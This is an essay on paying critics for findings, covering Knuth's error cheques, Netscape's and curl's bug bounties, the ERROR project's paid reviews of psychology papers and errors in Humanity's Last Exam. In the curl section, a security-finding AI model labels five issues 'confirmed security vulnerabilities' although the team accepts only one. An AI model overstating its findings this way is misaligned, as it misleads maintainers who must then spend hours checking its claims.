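# Paying for dissent when a finding can be checked, and when it cannot

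## What a payer needs to know before paying a critic

Paying for dissent means offering money to people who challenge a view held by the payer or the payer's community. Software companies pay strangers who find security flaws in their products, and a few authors pay readers who find mistakes in their books. In the 2020s, some charities and research funders began to pay for criticism of their own reasoning, including on the risks of artificial intelligence. Good criticism is much harder to tell from bad in some of these cases than in others.

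Suppose a group publishes a forecast of when AI will be able to do most office work. One reader writes that a total in the main table is wrong, which anyone with a calculator can confirm in a minute. Another writes that the whole forecast rests on a bad assumption, that progress will continue at the pace of the last few years. This objection may matter far more than the wrong total, but no calculation can settle it because it depends on future progress. If both readers ask for $500, the forecasters know that they owe it for the wrong total but have no agreed way to decide about the assumption.

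The wrong total is a checkable flaw, which is a mistake that both sides would acknowledge once shown it, such as a wrong sum, a bug in code or an invalid inference. The assumption about pace is an unverifiable premise, which is one that no test available at the time of payment can settle. A payer can make several kinds of offer. A bounty is a standing offer to pay for any submission that meets a stated condition. In a criticism contest, judges rank the critiques and pay for the best ones, whether or not anyone shows them to be right. In a bet, two sides stake money on a claim under rules they both accept beforehand, and the winner collects once events settle the claim.

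Paying for dissent works when a finding (the specific claim a critic submits) is much easier to check than to produce, and when the result of the check does not depend on the payer's opinion. Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has long run a small bounty that meets both conditions. He pays the first person who reports any given error in his books $2.56, because 256 pennies make one hexadecimal dollar, as his *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains. One winner, in *Knuth reward check*, describes an error in the first word of page one of *Computer Modern Typefaces*, which practically every reader must have missed but which takes only a glance to confirm.

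The scheme has cost Knuth little. According to Futility Closet's *Finders' Fees* (2009), he had written more than $20,000 in cheques since 1981, and most recipients framed them. Knuth (2008), in *Recent News*, counted only 9 cashed cheques among the first 275 he had sent since the start of 2006. He then switched to certificates from an imaginary bank, because criminals were using the account numbers on his cheques. He also complained there that several of his hardest new exercises had drawn no comments, and he thought it much more likely that readers had skipped them than that he had made no mistakes. So a lack of responses to a bounty is weak evidence that the work is sound, even when errors can be checked this well.

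### The payer's arithmetic

Let q be the share of submissions that are valid, V the value of a valid finding to the payer, R the reward, and c the cost of checking one submission. The payer spends c on everything that arrives and gains V − R on the valid part. On average a submission is therefore worth

q(V − R) − c

and the scheme pays for itself only if

q > c / (V − R).

In an invented example, a valid finding is worth $1,000 to the payer (V), the reward for it is $100 (R), and checking each submission costs $10 (c). The payer breaks even when about 1.1% of submissions are valid. If checking each submission instead takes a day of an expert's time, at $450, half of them must be valid. The reward matters much less here, because raising it from $100 to $500 while checking still costs $10 moves the break-even point only to 2%.

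*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models the same trade-off, with finders also deciding how long to spend checking their own reports. In its numerical example, a valid report is worth 10, processing any report costs 1, and 20% of discoveries are valid. The payer does best with a bounty of 2.07, at which an average report is worth about 0.59 by the formula above, and loses money at any bounty over 5.

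Their model also explains why q tends to be low. A finder who submits everything gets paid for all the valid discoveries anyway, so weeding out the invalid ones earns nothing. When a finder loses nothing by submitting an invalid report, the best choice is to do no checking and leave that work to the payer. The figures that Laszka and colleagues collected from bounty platforms fit this. HackerOne classed 54% of submissions as invalid before it began to screen senders more actively in 2015, and around 25% afterwards. In Bugcrowd's public programmes, the invalid share was 34.5% between January 2013 and June 2015.

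### When the check makes mistakes

So far the check has been perfect. Suppose instead that it accepts valid entries at rate s and invalid ones at rate f. The valid share of the entries that the payer rewards is then

qs / (qs + (1 − q)f).

If 5% of 2,000 submissions are valid and a check accepts 90% of those, the payer rewards 90 valid findings. If the check also accepts 1% of the 1,900 invalid submissions, the payer rewards 19 of those too, and about 83% of the paid submissions are valid. If it accepts 30% of the invalid submissions, the payer rewards 570 of them, and the valid share drops to about 14%. The check accepts valid submissions at the same rate in both cases, so the share drops only because it accepts more of the invalid ones, which are nineteen times as numerous.

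With the earlier figures for V, R and c, the payer's net gain is $59,100 at the lower error rate and $4,000 at the higher one, not counting any harm the payer does by acting on 570 mistaken criticisms.

Expert judges can be quite unreliable when they have no answer key. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 10% of submitted papers to two independent committees. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports that only about half of the papers one committee accepted would have been accepted by the other, against a quarter if acceptance had been random. Nobody can work out s or f from this result, because nobody knows which committee was right. For the same reason, a payer who asks judges to rate objections to a premise cannot work out how many of the winners deserved their money.

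### How entrants respond

The share of valid findings also depends on who expects to be paid. When the check is reliable, people with weak findings stay away or test them first. The winner who wrote *My Knuth reward check* (2011) thought he had found an error in a diagram, then realised he was confused. He next found a real error, but it was already on Knuth's list. He sent Knuth only his third find, so he had done most of the checking himself. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) derives the same effect for journals. Where submitting costs something, strict verification lowers the chance of success for authors who doubt their own papers, so more of them decide not to submit.

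A noisy check, by contrast, encourages weak entries, because they have a better chance of being paid. Adda and Ottaviani (2024), in *Grantmaking, grading on a curve, and the paradox of relative evaluation*, studied applications to the European Research Council and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the noise of a field's evaluation raised applications in that field by 0.4 standard deviations. The size of the effect may not carry over from grant applications to criticisms, but the direction is bad for a payer. If extra weak entries push q from 5% down to 2% while f stays at 30%, the valid share of paid entries falls from 14% to about 6%. The extra work may also make the judges less accurate. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models review noise as rising with the reviewers' load, based on data from another machine-learning conference.

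Payers can try to keep out weak reports by setting rules for submission. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists many rules that bounty platforms and software projects have adopted. Most are meant to prevent floods of AI-written reports like the one that led the open-source project curl to end its bounty in January 2026. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Cantina takes a deposit and keeps it if the report is spam. GitHub asks for a working demonstration of each bug.

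Such rules also hurt honest finders. In the base case of Oyama and colleagues' model, a tougher rule shrinks the pool of expert finders from about 26 to about 9, and a payer who leaves the bounty unchanged gains only if checking reports had been burdensome enough. The model contains no junk reports, which the rules are meant to reduce, so it understates the rules' benefit. Wrongful rejections also drive good finders away. The security company GitGuardian complained that reviewers had closed its reports of leaked private keys without payment because they wanted a proof of exploitation that would have amounted to an attack.

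Laszka and colleagues favour charging finders a small fee for each invalid report. With two types of finder, one better at checking its own reports, the fee raised the payer's best attainable result by 52%, compared with 31% for requiring a minimum accuracy record and 13% for capping the number of reports. The fee is a sensible remedy for software, but if a premise can't be verified, it would mean fining critics whenever the judges disagreed with them.

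### Five properties of a good check

A good check is cheap, decisive, agreed in advance, independent of the payer, and prompt. The checks in real schemes often have only some of these properties.

The payer's inequality concerns whether a check is cheap, not whether it is decisive, meaning that it ends the argument. Even in mathematics, a check may not be decisive. In a 2001 lecture, *All Questions Answered*, Knuth told of a professor who had published a supposedly fast method for a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast solution. Knuth and his graduate students found the flaw in a couple of hours. Knuth wrote to the professor, who replied months later that there was no error, and Knuth let the matter drop.

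In October 1995 Netscape launched its "Bugs Bounty", an early bounty for software flaws. It offered $1,000 for a security bug in the test versions of its Navigator 2.0 browser if the bug was new, Netscape could reproduce it, and it was severe "as defined by Netscape". The judges' decisions were final. Reproducing a bug is an easy and decisive check that gives the same result whoever does it. The severity condition was weaker because it depended on the payer's judgment. By December Netscape had paid two finders $1,000 each and sent gifts to 50 others, according to a newspaper item quoted in Ian's *Re: Pay-off Time for Bug-Busters* (1995), a mailing-list reply.

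The rules survive in *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), a mocking anonymous post that raised a different kind of objection. Navigator let a web server keep a connection open and push new material to the user's machine at any time. The post said this placed far too much trust in a stranger's server, cited a US Defense Department security standard, and asked whether reporting it would earn a bounty. Netscape had designed the browser to work that way and advertised the feature, so reproducing the behaviour would not have settled whether it was a flaw.

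Seven years later, the weak points of Netscape's bounty were its timing and its rules. According to *Netscape Problems* (2002), a finder writing as zen-parse began reporting browser flaws on 30 June. In September a Netscape employee told him that all of them potentially qualified, but the employee was still working out how serious some were. By 26 November zen-parse had no decision. Another team complained that Netscape had changed the guidelines while the team's reports were waiting, so that only flaws in the newest version counted. The September reply suggests, though, that Netscape meant to honour older reports under the older terms. The Mozilla Foundation started its own bounty in 2004, offering $500 for critical bugs "as judged by" its staff (Mozilla, *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities*, 2004).

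Knuth also judges claims against his own work, and he is slow to do it. In 2001 he said that he would next look at possible errors in TeX, his typesetting program, in about 2003. Neither habit has done much harm, because anyone who owns the book can see the misprint and his opinion hardly matters. A payer can check a finding personally without compromising independence if a different checker would reach the same answer.

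### Paying without checking

There is a reasonable case for paying critics even when nobody can verify what they say. A contest has a fixed purse, P. If N people enter and reading each entry costs c, the payer spends P + Nc. The contest is worth running if the attention, new arguments and people it draws to the subject are worth more than that. This calculation does not depend on the valid share q, so a funder that offers prizes for changing its mind can reason this way without claiming that the winners are right.

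Some evidence from bounties supports this. The book chapter *Implementation Flaws* recounts that Netscape made its offer after newspaper reports of security holes had shaken public confidence in its browser. Laszka and colleagues list a public signal of commitment as one benefit of a bug bounty. Knuth thought it was useful in itself to let users know that their error reports were welcome. TrueTeX, a software maker whose account includes errors reported to Knuth, says that the real reward is the honour of his recognition, not the money.

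In all of these schemes, however, the payer checks the findings. A Knuth cheque is an honour because it certifies a real mistake, and Netscape could hardly have reassured the public by paying for bugs it could not reproduce. A contest without verification has to attract attention some other way, and the payer needs a measure of success other than the number of entries, because careless checking also increases that number.

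## The curl bug bounty, 2019 to 2026

The curl project ran its bounty for almost seven years, until checking reports became too much work. curl is a free program and code library that other software uses to move data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles.

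Few people maintain curl. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, counted five maintainers at the project's annual meeting in May 2026. During the bounty, a security team of seven judged reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to harm users. Stenberg was the only member of that team who worked on curl full-time.

### From a report to a payment

A finder opened a private case on HackerOne, a website that handles security reports for software projects. A thorough report identified the faulty code and the affected version, explained how an attacker could reach the fault, and gave steps or a small program to reproduce it. Some also proposed a fix. The team read the code and the relevant protocol documents, tried to reproduce the problem and questioned the finder. According to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*, the team typically took 36 hours after receiving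 a report to conclude with reasonable confidence that it described a security problem.

The team then rated the flaw as low, medium, high or critical, sometimes against the finder's wishes. It wrote a patch, worked out when the bug had entered the code, and published an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Finally, the finder received roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one or almost $5,000 for a high one.

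Donations to curl funded the first rewards. The Internet Bug Bounty, which raises money from large companies, later took over the payments and gave curl an extra 20% for each one. So when bad reports became a problem, they took up reviewers' time but didn't use up the project's money.

### Exploits and claims

A maintainer can confirm a flaw by running a working exploit, but when a report only claims that some code can fail, somebody has to investigate whether it can. On 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user with a decent record reported that curl's code for WebSocket, a two-way connection protocol, could write past the end of its allotted memory. The report was tidy and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the fault, asked where it was, and got a string of invented answers. He closed the case that afternoon.

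A report can include what looks like an exploit and still be false. In May 2025 a reporter sent curl a supposed attack on HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, with a proof of concept (code meant to demonstrate the flaw), set-up instructions and output from a debugger. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*, reporting a talk by Stenberg). Requiring a proof of concept with every report therefore helps only if somebody runs the code, because a reporter can also make up the output.

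Payment can also be disputed when a finder has demonstrated a real bug. In March 2022 a finder reported that a malicious server could trap curl in an endless loop by closing a connection in the middle of a message. Stenberg agreed that this was a bug, and the project fixed it. But he decided it was not a vulnerability, because a server can always stall a transfer indefinitely and the loop seriously affected only applications that already allowed this. The finder, who had a reward at stake, disagreed. In April 2026 Stenberg confirmed another flaw, then reclassified it as "just a bug", as he wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, one of his weekly emails.

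Running the code can show that curl misbehaves, but the team must still judge whether the misbehaviour endangers anyone. The team publishes reports after closing them, including rejected ones, so that outsiders can examine those judgements.

The project handles proposed code changes more easily. About 200 automated jobs build and test each change, and no maintainer needs to look at it until it passes. Stenberg said in January 2026 that AI-written junk had not been a problem among these changes.

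### What a valid finding cost

The bounty produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000 in rewards, according to Stenberg's final count in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Skilled regulars earned most of the money. Five people received 44 of the first 69 awards, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, received 25.

In the first five and a half years, 73 of 477 reports (about 15%) were valid. Another 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described no fault. Many of these last came from people hoping for easy money, who pasted the output of automatic scanners or complained that curl's website exposed information that was already public. The team usually dismissed such reports within minutes.

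In 2025 the confirmed rate fell below 5%, and bad reports were also taking longer to reject. Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops*, published that July, that each report occupied three or four people for perhaps 30 minutes each, and sometimes as long as three hours. At the midpoints, 3.5 people spend 1.75 hours each, or about six person-hours per report. Each valid finding then takes about 41 person-hours when 15% of reports are valid, and about 122 when 5% are.

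The midpoint probably overstates the usual time, since three hours was exceptional. If three people spend half an hour each, the figures are 10 and 30. But the real increase was probably more than threefold, because the older junk took so little time to reject.

If a maintainer's hour is worth $50, 122 hours cost $6,100, five times the average reward of $1,220. In the payer's inequality, q had fallen and c had risen. Somebody else was paying the reward, so cutting it could help curl only by discouraging bad reports.

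### Why the scheme broke down

People who sent bad reports had always faced little penalty, but writing a convincing one used to take knowledge and effort. AI chatbots removed most of that effort and made more work for the reader, because a long, well-written report takes longer to disprove than an obviously silly one. In *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, Stenberg mentioned a 736-line report. He blamed the habit of labelling every report critical on the top reward of $10,000, which was for critical flaws.

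However, a perfect detector of AI-written reports would not have saved the bounty. Stenberg classed about 20% of the submissions in the first half of 2025 as "AI slop", his term for careless machine-made reports. If he had been able to delete all of these, the valid share would have risen only from 5% to about 6%. Most of the invalid reports were not obviously written by AI, although he suspected that AI had misled many of their senders. By December, a ban on AI would also have excluded good findings. Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* that AI-powered tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

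The project tried several ways to reduce bad reports before it stopped offering rewards. In May 2025 it began asking every reporter whether they had used AI, and it promised to immediately ban anyone who submitted slop. Stenberg wrote in the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, that the team had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. Reporters admitted to using AI in three or four cases and then stopped admitting it. Bans and HackerOne's reputation penalties did little, because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule worked somewhat better, but bad reports kept coming.

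Stenberg also considered an entry fee, similar to the charge Laszka and colleagues favour for invalid reports. He rejected it because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would put off some people with genuine findings. The second reason matters more for a volunteer project that wants to hear from strangers.

In one week that December, the team confirmed none of the twelve reports it received through HackerOne, according to *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. Stenberg ended all rewards on 31 January 2026. His reasons were the AI slop, worse reports from humans, and reporters who fought to have a flaw rated as serious but would not help fix it.

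He was not sure this would work. Many senders seemed to believe they were helping, and they might continue without the money. HackerOne had also told him that report volumes at other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the same year. An audience member at his talk had seen reports rise 600% at a project that had never offered a bounty.

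### The reports improve

When curl ended its rewards, it also left HackerOne for the reporting system on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The move went badly, partly because the team could not publish rejected reports on GitHub or label them as slop. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March 2026 but did not bring back the rewards.

By late April, almost every report showed signs of AI use, and most were very good. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as in 2024, and that reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. More of the rest also identified real bugs. By about the end of May, the team was receiving more than one report a day.

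Each valid finding again took little work, but the total work had grown. At six person-hours per report, one report a day takes 42 hours a week, compared with 12 in the first half of 2025, when two reports arrived each week. Valid findings also need patches and advisories. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

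A report from one of the strongest AI models available still took the curl team several hours to check. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had restricted access to its new model Mythos because the model was skilled at finding security flaws. Someone with access ran it on curl's code and in May sent the project a report of five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", a label that came from the model itself. The team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and the fourth was an ordinary bug, as Stenberg explained in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

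The same report described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with barely any false alarms among them. Mythos was therefore much better at finding bugs than at deciding which ones were security problems, at least on this one project. Curl was also a hard target, because fixes prompted by other AI tools had removed two or three hundred bugs over the previous eight to ten months. A review in June had a similar outcome. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues of varying severity. When Stenberg wrote *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

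The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports, by form or by email, from 1 July until 3 August (Stenberg 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). Several other open-source projects took similar breaks. In August, Stenberg called curl's break possibly the project's best decision in a long while (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*). He knew of no attacks that had resulted, but said it was too early to tell.

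He had expected many saved-up reports when the form reopened. Only seven arrived in the first week, one of them valid, according to *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. The relief did not last. The release planned for 14 October was to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including the first high-severity one since 2023.

### Less money or better tools

The confirmed rate recovered within months of the last reward, so one explanation is that the people who wanted easy money left. Another is that AI tools improved enough for the same kind of sender to find real flaws. When asked what had changed in March, Stenberg (bagder on social media) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", although he had ended the rewards only a month before.

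The tools are probably a better explanation than the end of rewards for the higher share of valid reports. For every 100 reports in 2025, 5 were valid. If ending rewards had only driven away bad reports until 15% of the rest were valid, about 33 reports would have remained, including the same 5 valid ones. Instead, in spring 2026 curl received about 200 reports in the time it had taken to receive 100 in 2025, and about 30 of them were valid. Ending a reward can discourage bad reports, but it has no obvious way of producing six times as many good ones. Reports that were not vulnerabilities also increased, from 95 to about 170, although more of them identified ordinary bugs.

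When Stenberg asked other maintainers on social media, people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But curl's decision about its own rewards can't explain a change at so many other projects. One of the 27 was Ruby, which HackerOne had counted among the projects paying bounties only three months earlier.

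The timing is harder to interpret. Four days after the rewards ended, Stenberg posted that stopping them might not make much difference. In *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, he reported fewer submissions but also some slop, and he could not tell whether the move to GitHub had caused the drop. By the end of the month the flow had shrunk substantially. People looking for easy money may have taken a few weeks to notice that the bounty had ended, in which case part of the improvement in March was a delayed effect.

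Better tools very probably explain the extra valid findings, while the end of rewards may explain some of the disappearance of slop. Nobody can say how much, because within about two months curl stopped paying rewards, changed platform twice and began to receive better AI-assisted reports. Comparing the share of reports confirmed over the same months in projects that kept paying and projects that stopped would help to separate the effect of better tools from that of ending rewards.

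People have kept finding many vulnerabilities in curl since the bounty ended. By the end of May, the project expected to publish its thirtieth vulnerability of 2026 before July, although a few of the thirty dated from the bounty's last weeks. The bounty had produced 87 in almost seven years. Less prominent projects might receive fewer findings without rewards, since finding a flaw in curl earns a person a reputation.

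## Paying for errors in published research

The curl team had more reports than it could check, but those who offer money for finding errors in scientific papers have had few people willing to look. Once somebody has found a wrong formula or a miscopied number, a second person can often confirm it in minutes.

### The Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on public debt and economic growth in 20 rich countries. They reported that in years when a government's debt exceeded 90% of annual national output, the economy shrank by 0.1% on average. The paper was very influential in Europe, where it helped the case for austerity.

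Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class assignment. Reinhart and Rogoff gave him their data, and he found that a key calculation in their spreadsheet covered only 15 of the 20 countries, as Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* recounted in August 2024. In *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013), Herndon and two economists at his university, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, recalculated average growth in the high-debt years as 2.2% rather than −0.1%.

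The spreadsheet mistake explained only about 0.3 points of that difference. Herndon and his co-authors attributed the rest to missing years of data and to how Reinhart and Rogoff weighted the countries. They gave each country equal weight, however many high-debt years it had. One year in New Zealand, with growth of −7.6%, therefore counted as much as 19 years in the United Kingdom, with average growth of 2.4%.

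Anyone who opens the spreadsheet can see that the formula stops five rows too early. The weighting is harder to call a mistake, because 19 consecutive years in one country are not independent of each other, and an economist could reasonably give them less weight than 19 independent observations. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended the weighting and their overall conclusion.

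The correction did not end the argument about austerity. In the recalculated figures, growth was still about a percentage point lower when debt was above 90% of GDP than in the band just below. Fixing the formula can't show whether debt slows growth, as supporters of austerity could say, or slow growth drives up debt, as opponents could reply.

A bounty claim for the formula error would have been very easy to check. But the error went unnoticed in an influential paper for three years, and was discovered because a student happened to choose that paper for his homework.

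### How ERROR works

Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, uses this case to argue that finding mistakes in science should not depend on chance. In February 2024 he launched ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) with Ian Hussey, also at Bern, and Ruben Arslan, then at Leipzig. The university gave the project 250,000 Swiss francs over four years, and the team planned to examine about 100 papers.

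ERROR commissions its reviews, although its team calls it a bug bounty. The team picks papers in psychology and neighbouring fields that appeared in respected journals since January 2015 and that other researchers still cite regularly. After asking the authors for permission and for their data and code, the team looks for a reviewer with the technical skill and no conflict of interest. The reviewer searches for bugs in the code, differences between the code and the text, statistics that don't support the conclusions, and inaccurate citations. Because the team chooses the reviewers, it does not have to sort through weak reports from strangers.

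Elson explained the need for consent in a letter that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog (Gelman 2025, *The ERROR project*). Researchers often do not share their data and code, so a reviewer can do little without the authors' help. Elson also thought the research community would tolerate the project better if it was voluntary. He acknowledged that many highly cited papers would therefore go unexamined.

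Reviewers receive a base fee of 250 to 1,000 francs even if they find no errors, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that rises with the severity of any errors they find. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*, the top bonus is for a review that leads ERROR to recommend retraction. The Swiss research magazine Horizons gave a lower maximum bonus of 2,000 francs in *PEER REVIEW* (2024). Authors get 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

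A commenter on Gelman's blog worried that an author could plant a mistake and split the reward with a friend. Elson replied that the author would have to hide the error, then hope for years that the paper became influential, all for a few thousand francs. ERROR also does not let authors propose their own papers or choose their reviewers.

The ERROR project itself decides how serious an error is, according to its University of Bern page. A researcher acting as "recommender" considers the review and the authors' reply, then publishes a decision. ERROR is more independent than Netscape was in judging its own browser, because ERROR did not write the papers. But it needs authors to volunteer, which could tempt it to be lenient.

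### A major error in a study of police killings

The first review to find a serious problem examined Hehman, Flake and Calanchini (2018), *Disproportionate Use of Lethal Force in Policing Is Associated With Regional Racial Biases of Residents*. The study used scores from Implicit Association Tests, which time how quickly people pair Black and White faces with good and bad words, to measure prejudice, or with weapons and harmless objects, to measure a stereotype. The study found that police killed disproportionately many Black people in regions where White residents had higher scores, even after the analysis adjusted for major demographic differences.

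The reviewer, Will Lowe, questioned how the study measured "disproportionately". Its outcome variable was a difference between two proportions, which did not properly adjust for the Black share of the population. Suppose that in two regions police kill Black residents at twice the rate of other residents. In the first, 5% of residents are Black, and Black people make up about 9.5% of those killed, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. In the second, 30% are Black, and they make up about 46% of those killed, a difference of 16 points. Black residents' relative risk is the same in both regions, yet the measure is more than three times as high in the second. Anything that tends to be higher in regions with larger Black populations can then appear correlated with police killings.

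In a model that handled population shares better, the link between prejudice scores and killings was no longer statistically significant, but the link with the weapons stereotype remained. *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)*, which ERROR published in January 2025, classed this as a "Major Error that affects a core conclusion" and recommended that the authors seek a correction from the journal. Eric Hehman announced the verdict on social media, and ERROR shared posts from other researchers praising him for doing so.

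Lowe's finding was harder to verify than Herndon's. Anyone with the data can run both models and get the same numbers, but judging which model answers the question requires understanding the statistics. Researchers who offer bounties on their own work treat this kind of finding differently from errors that are easier to check. In *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan offers €200 for a coding error that changes a conclusion in one of his papers, but €100 for a better statistical model that does so. He adds that the amounts don't depend only on how serious the problem is. Alexander Max Bauer, who runs a similar scheme, pays only for objective errors and excludes "matters of opinion or interpretation", a rule that might have excluded Lowe's finding if read strictly.

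An error's severity can also depend on the rest of the paper. Florian Pargent reviewed a 2017 study that used machine learning to predict romantic attraction. He found small slips, such as a count of 38 predictors where there were 40, and objected that one analysis probably made the predictions look better than they were. This could have been serious, but the researchers had also tested their models on a separate group of people, with more modest results. *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* therefore classed all the errors as minor and did not recommend a correction.

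### Too few authors and too few reviewers

By August 2024 ERROR had selected 134 papers, and authors had agreed to a review of only 17. Most did not answer. Some no longer had the data, and others said they could not legally share it.

By July 2025 the project had published four reviews, one of which had found a major error. Four reviews are far too few to estimate how common major errors are in the literature, because the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 81%. The sample is probably also biased towards sound papers, since authors who doubt their work or have lost track of their files have good reason to ignore the invitation. To reach 100 reviews by January 2028, ERROR would have had to publish more than three a month after July 2025.

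Getting permission and finding reviewers both contributed to the delay, but a lack of money did not. Even if all four reviews had earned the highest fees and bonuses, ERROR would have paid reviewers and authors 15,000 francs, or 6% of its budget. Hussey told Nature that a reviewer may need more technical knowledge than the authors. The people with that knowledge are often doctoral students or postdocs, who may harm their careers by casting doubt on established researchers' work.

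A possible reviewer has to weigh the pay against both the work and that risk. Let F be the base fee, B the bonus and p the chance of earning it. Let t be the time the review takes, w what that time is worth, and K the expected cost to the reviewer's career. For someone who cares only about money and career, the job is worth taking if

F + pB > wt + K.

A postdoc earning $58,000 a year makes about $1,115 a week. At the exchange rate in Nature's article, the highest base fee is worth about $1,160 and the highest bonus about $2,890. If the postdoc has a 5% chance of getting that bonus, the expected pay for a review is about $1,300. A review that takes one week leaves $190 above salary to make up for any risk of offending a future employer. If it takes two weeks, the postdoc is $925 worse off before counting that risk. Doubling the bonus would add only $145 to the expected pay, because the postdoc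 probably won't get it.

The first completed review avoided most of these problems. The author, Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa, went to college with Elson. He wanted to put forward a paper he had written alone, partly to avoid exposing a former student who did not yet have a permanent job. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack, was already a professor at Stanford. In an interview for The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, Wessel suggested that $1,000 could persuade a postdoc to look for a bug in a prominent paper. That is plausible for a week's work, but the interview contains no evidence about postdocs who have had to criticise somebody powerful.

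This review also showed how long a thorough search can take. Poldrack checked 10% of the earlier studies surveyed in Wessel's paper. He found some miscopied values, a few missed papers and a coding mistake in one figure, none of which changed the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study in the survey, and they found more mistakes but also introduced some new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error without noticing it. Nature reported that, in a simulation he ran, the chance of at least one remaining error was 96%. The journal's editor decided that no correction was necessary.

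Critics may also give up because a correct finding often has little effect. In The Jakarta Post's *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (2026), a group of researchers describe trying to correct two studies of tropical crops. Their correction to a 2023 Nature paper on rubber plantations took almost two years to appear, by which time other work had cited the paper 98 times. Their reply to a palm oil study was still under review nearly a year after that study came out. This is the critics' own account, and the palm oil dispute is unresolved. Delays are common even when the concerns are serious. ERROR drew attention to a group that warned journals in 2019 about 172 clinical trials. More than five years later, the group found that journals had retracted only 22 of them.

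### A bounty on an AI test

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI released in 2025 to test AI models. After the first release, they ran a public bounty for errors and removed faulty questions. Critics did not need an author's consent, because the questions and answers were public, and they had less reason to fear for their careers. That July, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers then had experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated an error rate of about 18% in those subjects.

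The makers' method of choosing questions probably let in many of the errors. They kept a question only if leading AI models failed it, but when the official answer is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked as a failure. Suppose 5% of proposed questions have wrong official answers, and models correctly answer 90% of the sound ones. The filter then removes 90% of the sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones, so about a third of those left are faulty. The expert reviewers were not expected to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

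The bounty missed these errors even though it was open to everyone. Checking many of the questions takes a specialist and a literature search, and someone who spends an afternoon on one may only confirm that the official answer is right. The gap between 29% and 18% also suggests that experts do not always agree on which answers are wrong, although the two reviews covered somewhat different questions.

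### Larger rewards and different ones

ERROR could pay higher fees if it examined fewer papers. If it spent its whole budget on fees, it could pay 10,000 francs for each of 25 reviews, enough for several weeks of a postdoc's time. Its estimate of how common errors are would be less precise, but 25 finished reviews would still be more useful than four.

The benefits of finding an error can far exceed any of these fees. Elson, Hussey and colleagues write in *ERЯOR* that the costs of an undetected error include the later grants that build on it and the better projects that go unfunded. Research funders would get most of the savings from a correction, so Elson has tried to persuade them to pay for reviews of the work they support.

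Short sellers have already paid for work that exposes problems in published research, because they can profit from it directly. A short seller borrows shares in a company, sells them, and buys them back later, making money if the price has fallen. *Bounty Hunters for Science* (Said, 2025) describes two cases in Alzheimer's research. In one, short sellers betting against a drug company paid the scientist who exposed apparent misconduct in the research behind its drug, which the company had tested on 2,000 patients. In the other, short sellers helped uncover doctored images in the work of another researcher, one of whose papers had about 2,300 citations.

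These payments bought findings that academic science had failed for years to produce. But they can't replace ERROR, because a short seller needs a company whose shares will fall, and most psychology papers involve no such company. A short seller can also profit from a false accusation if investors believe it for long enough. This risk is lower with doctored images, because outsiders can compare the pictures themselves.

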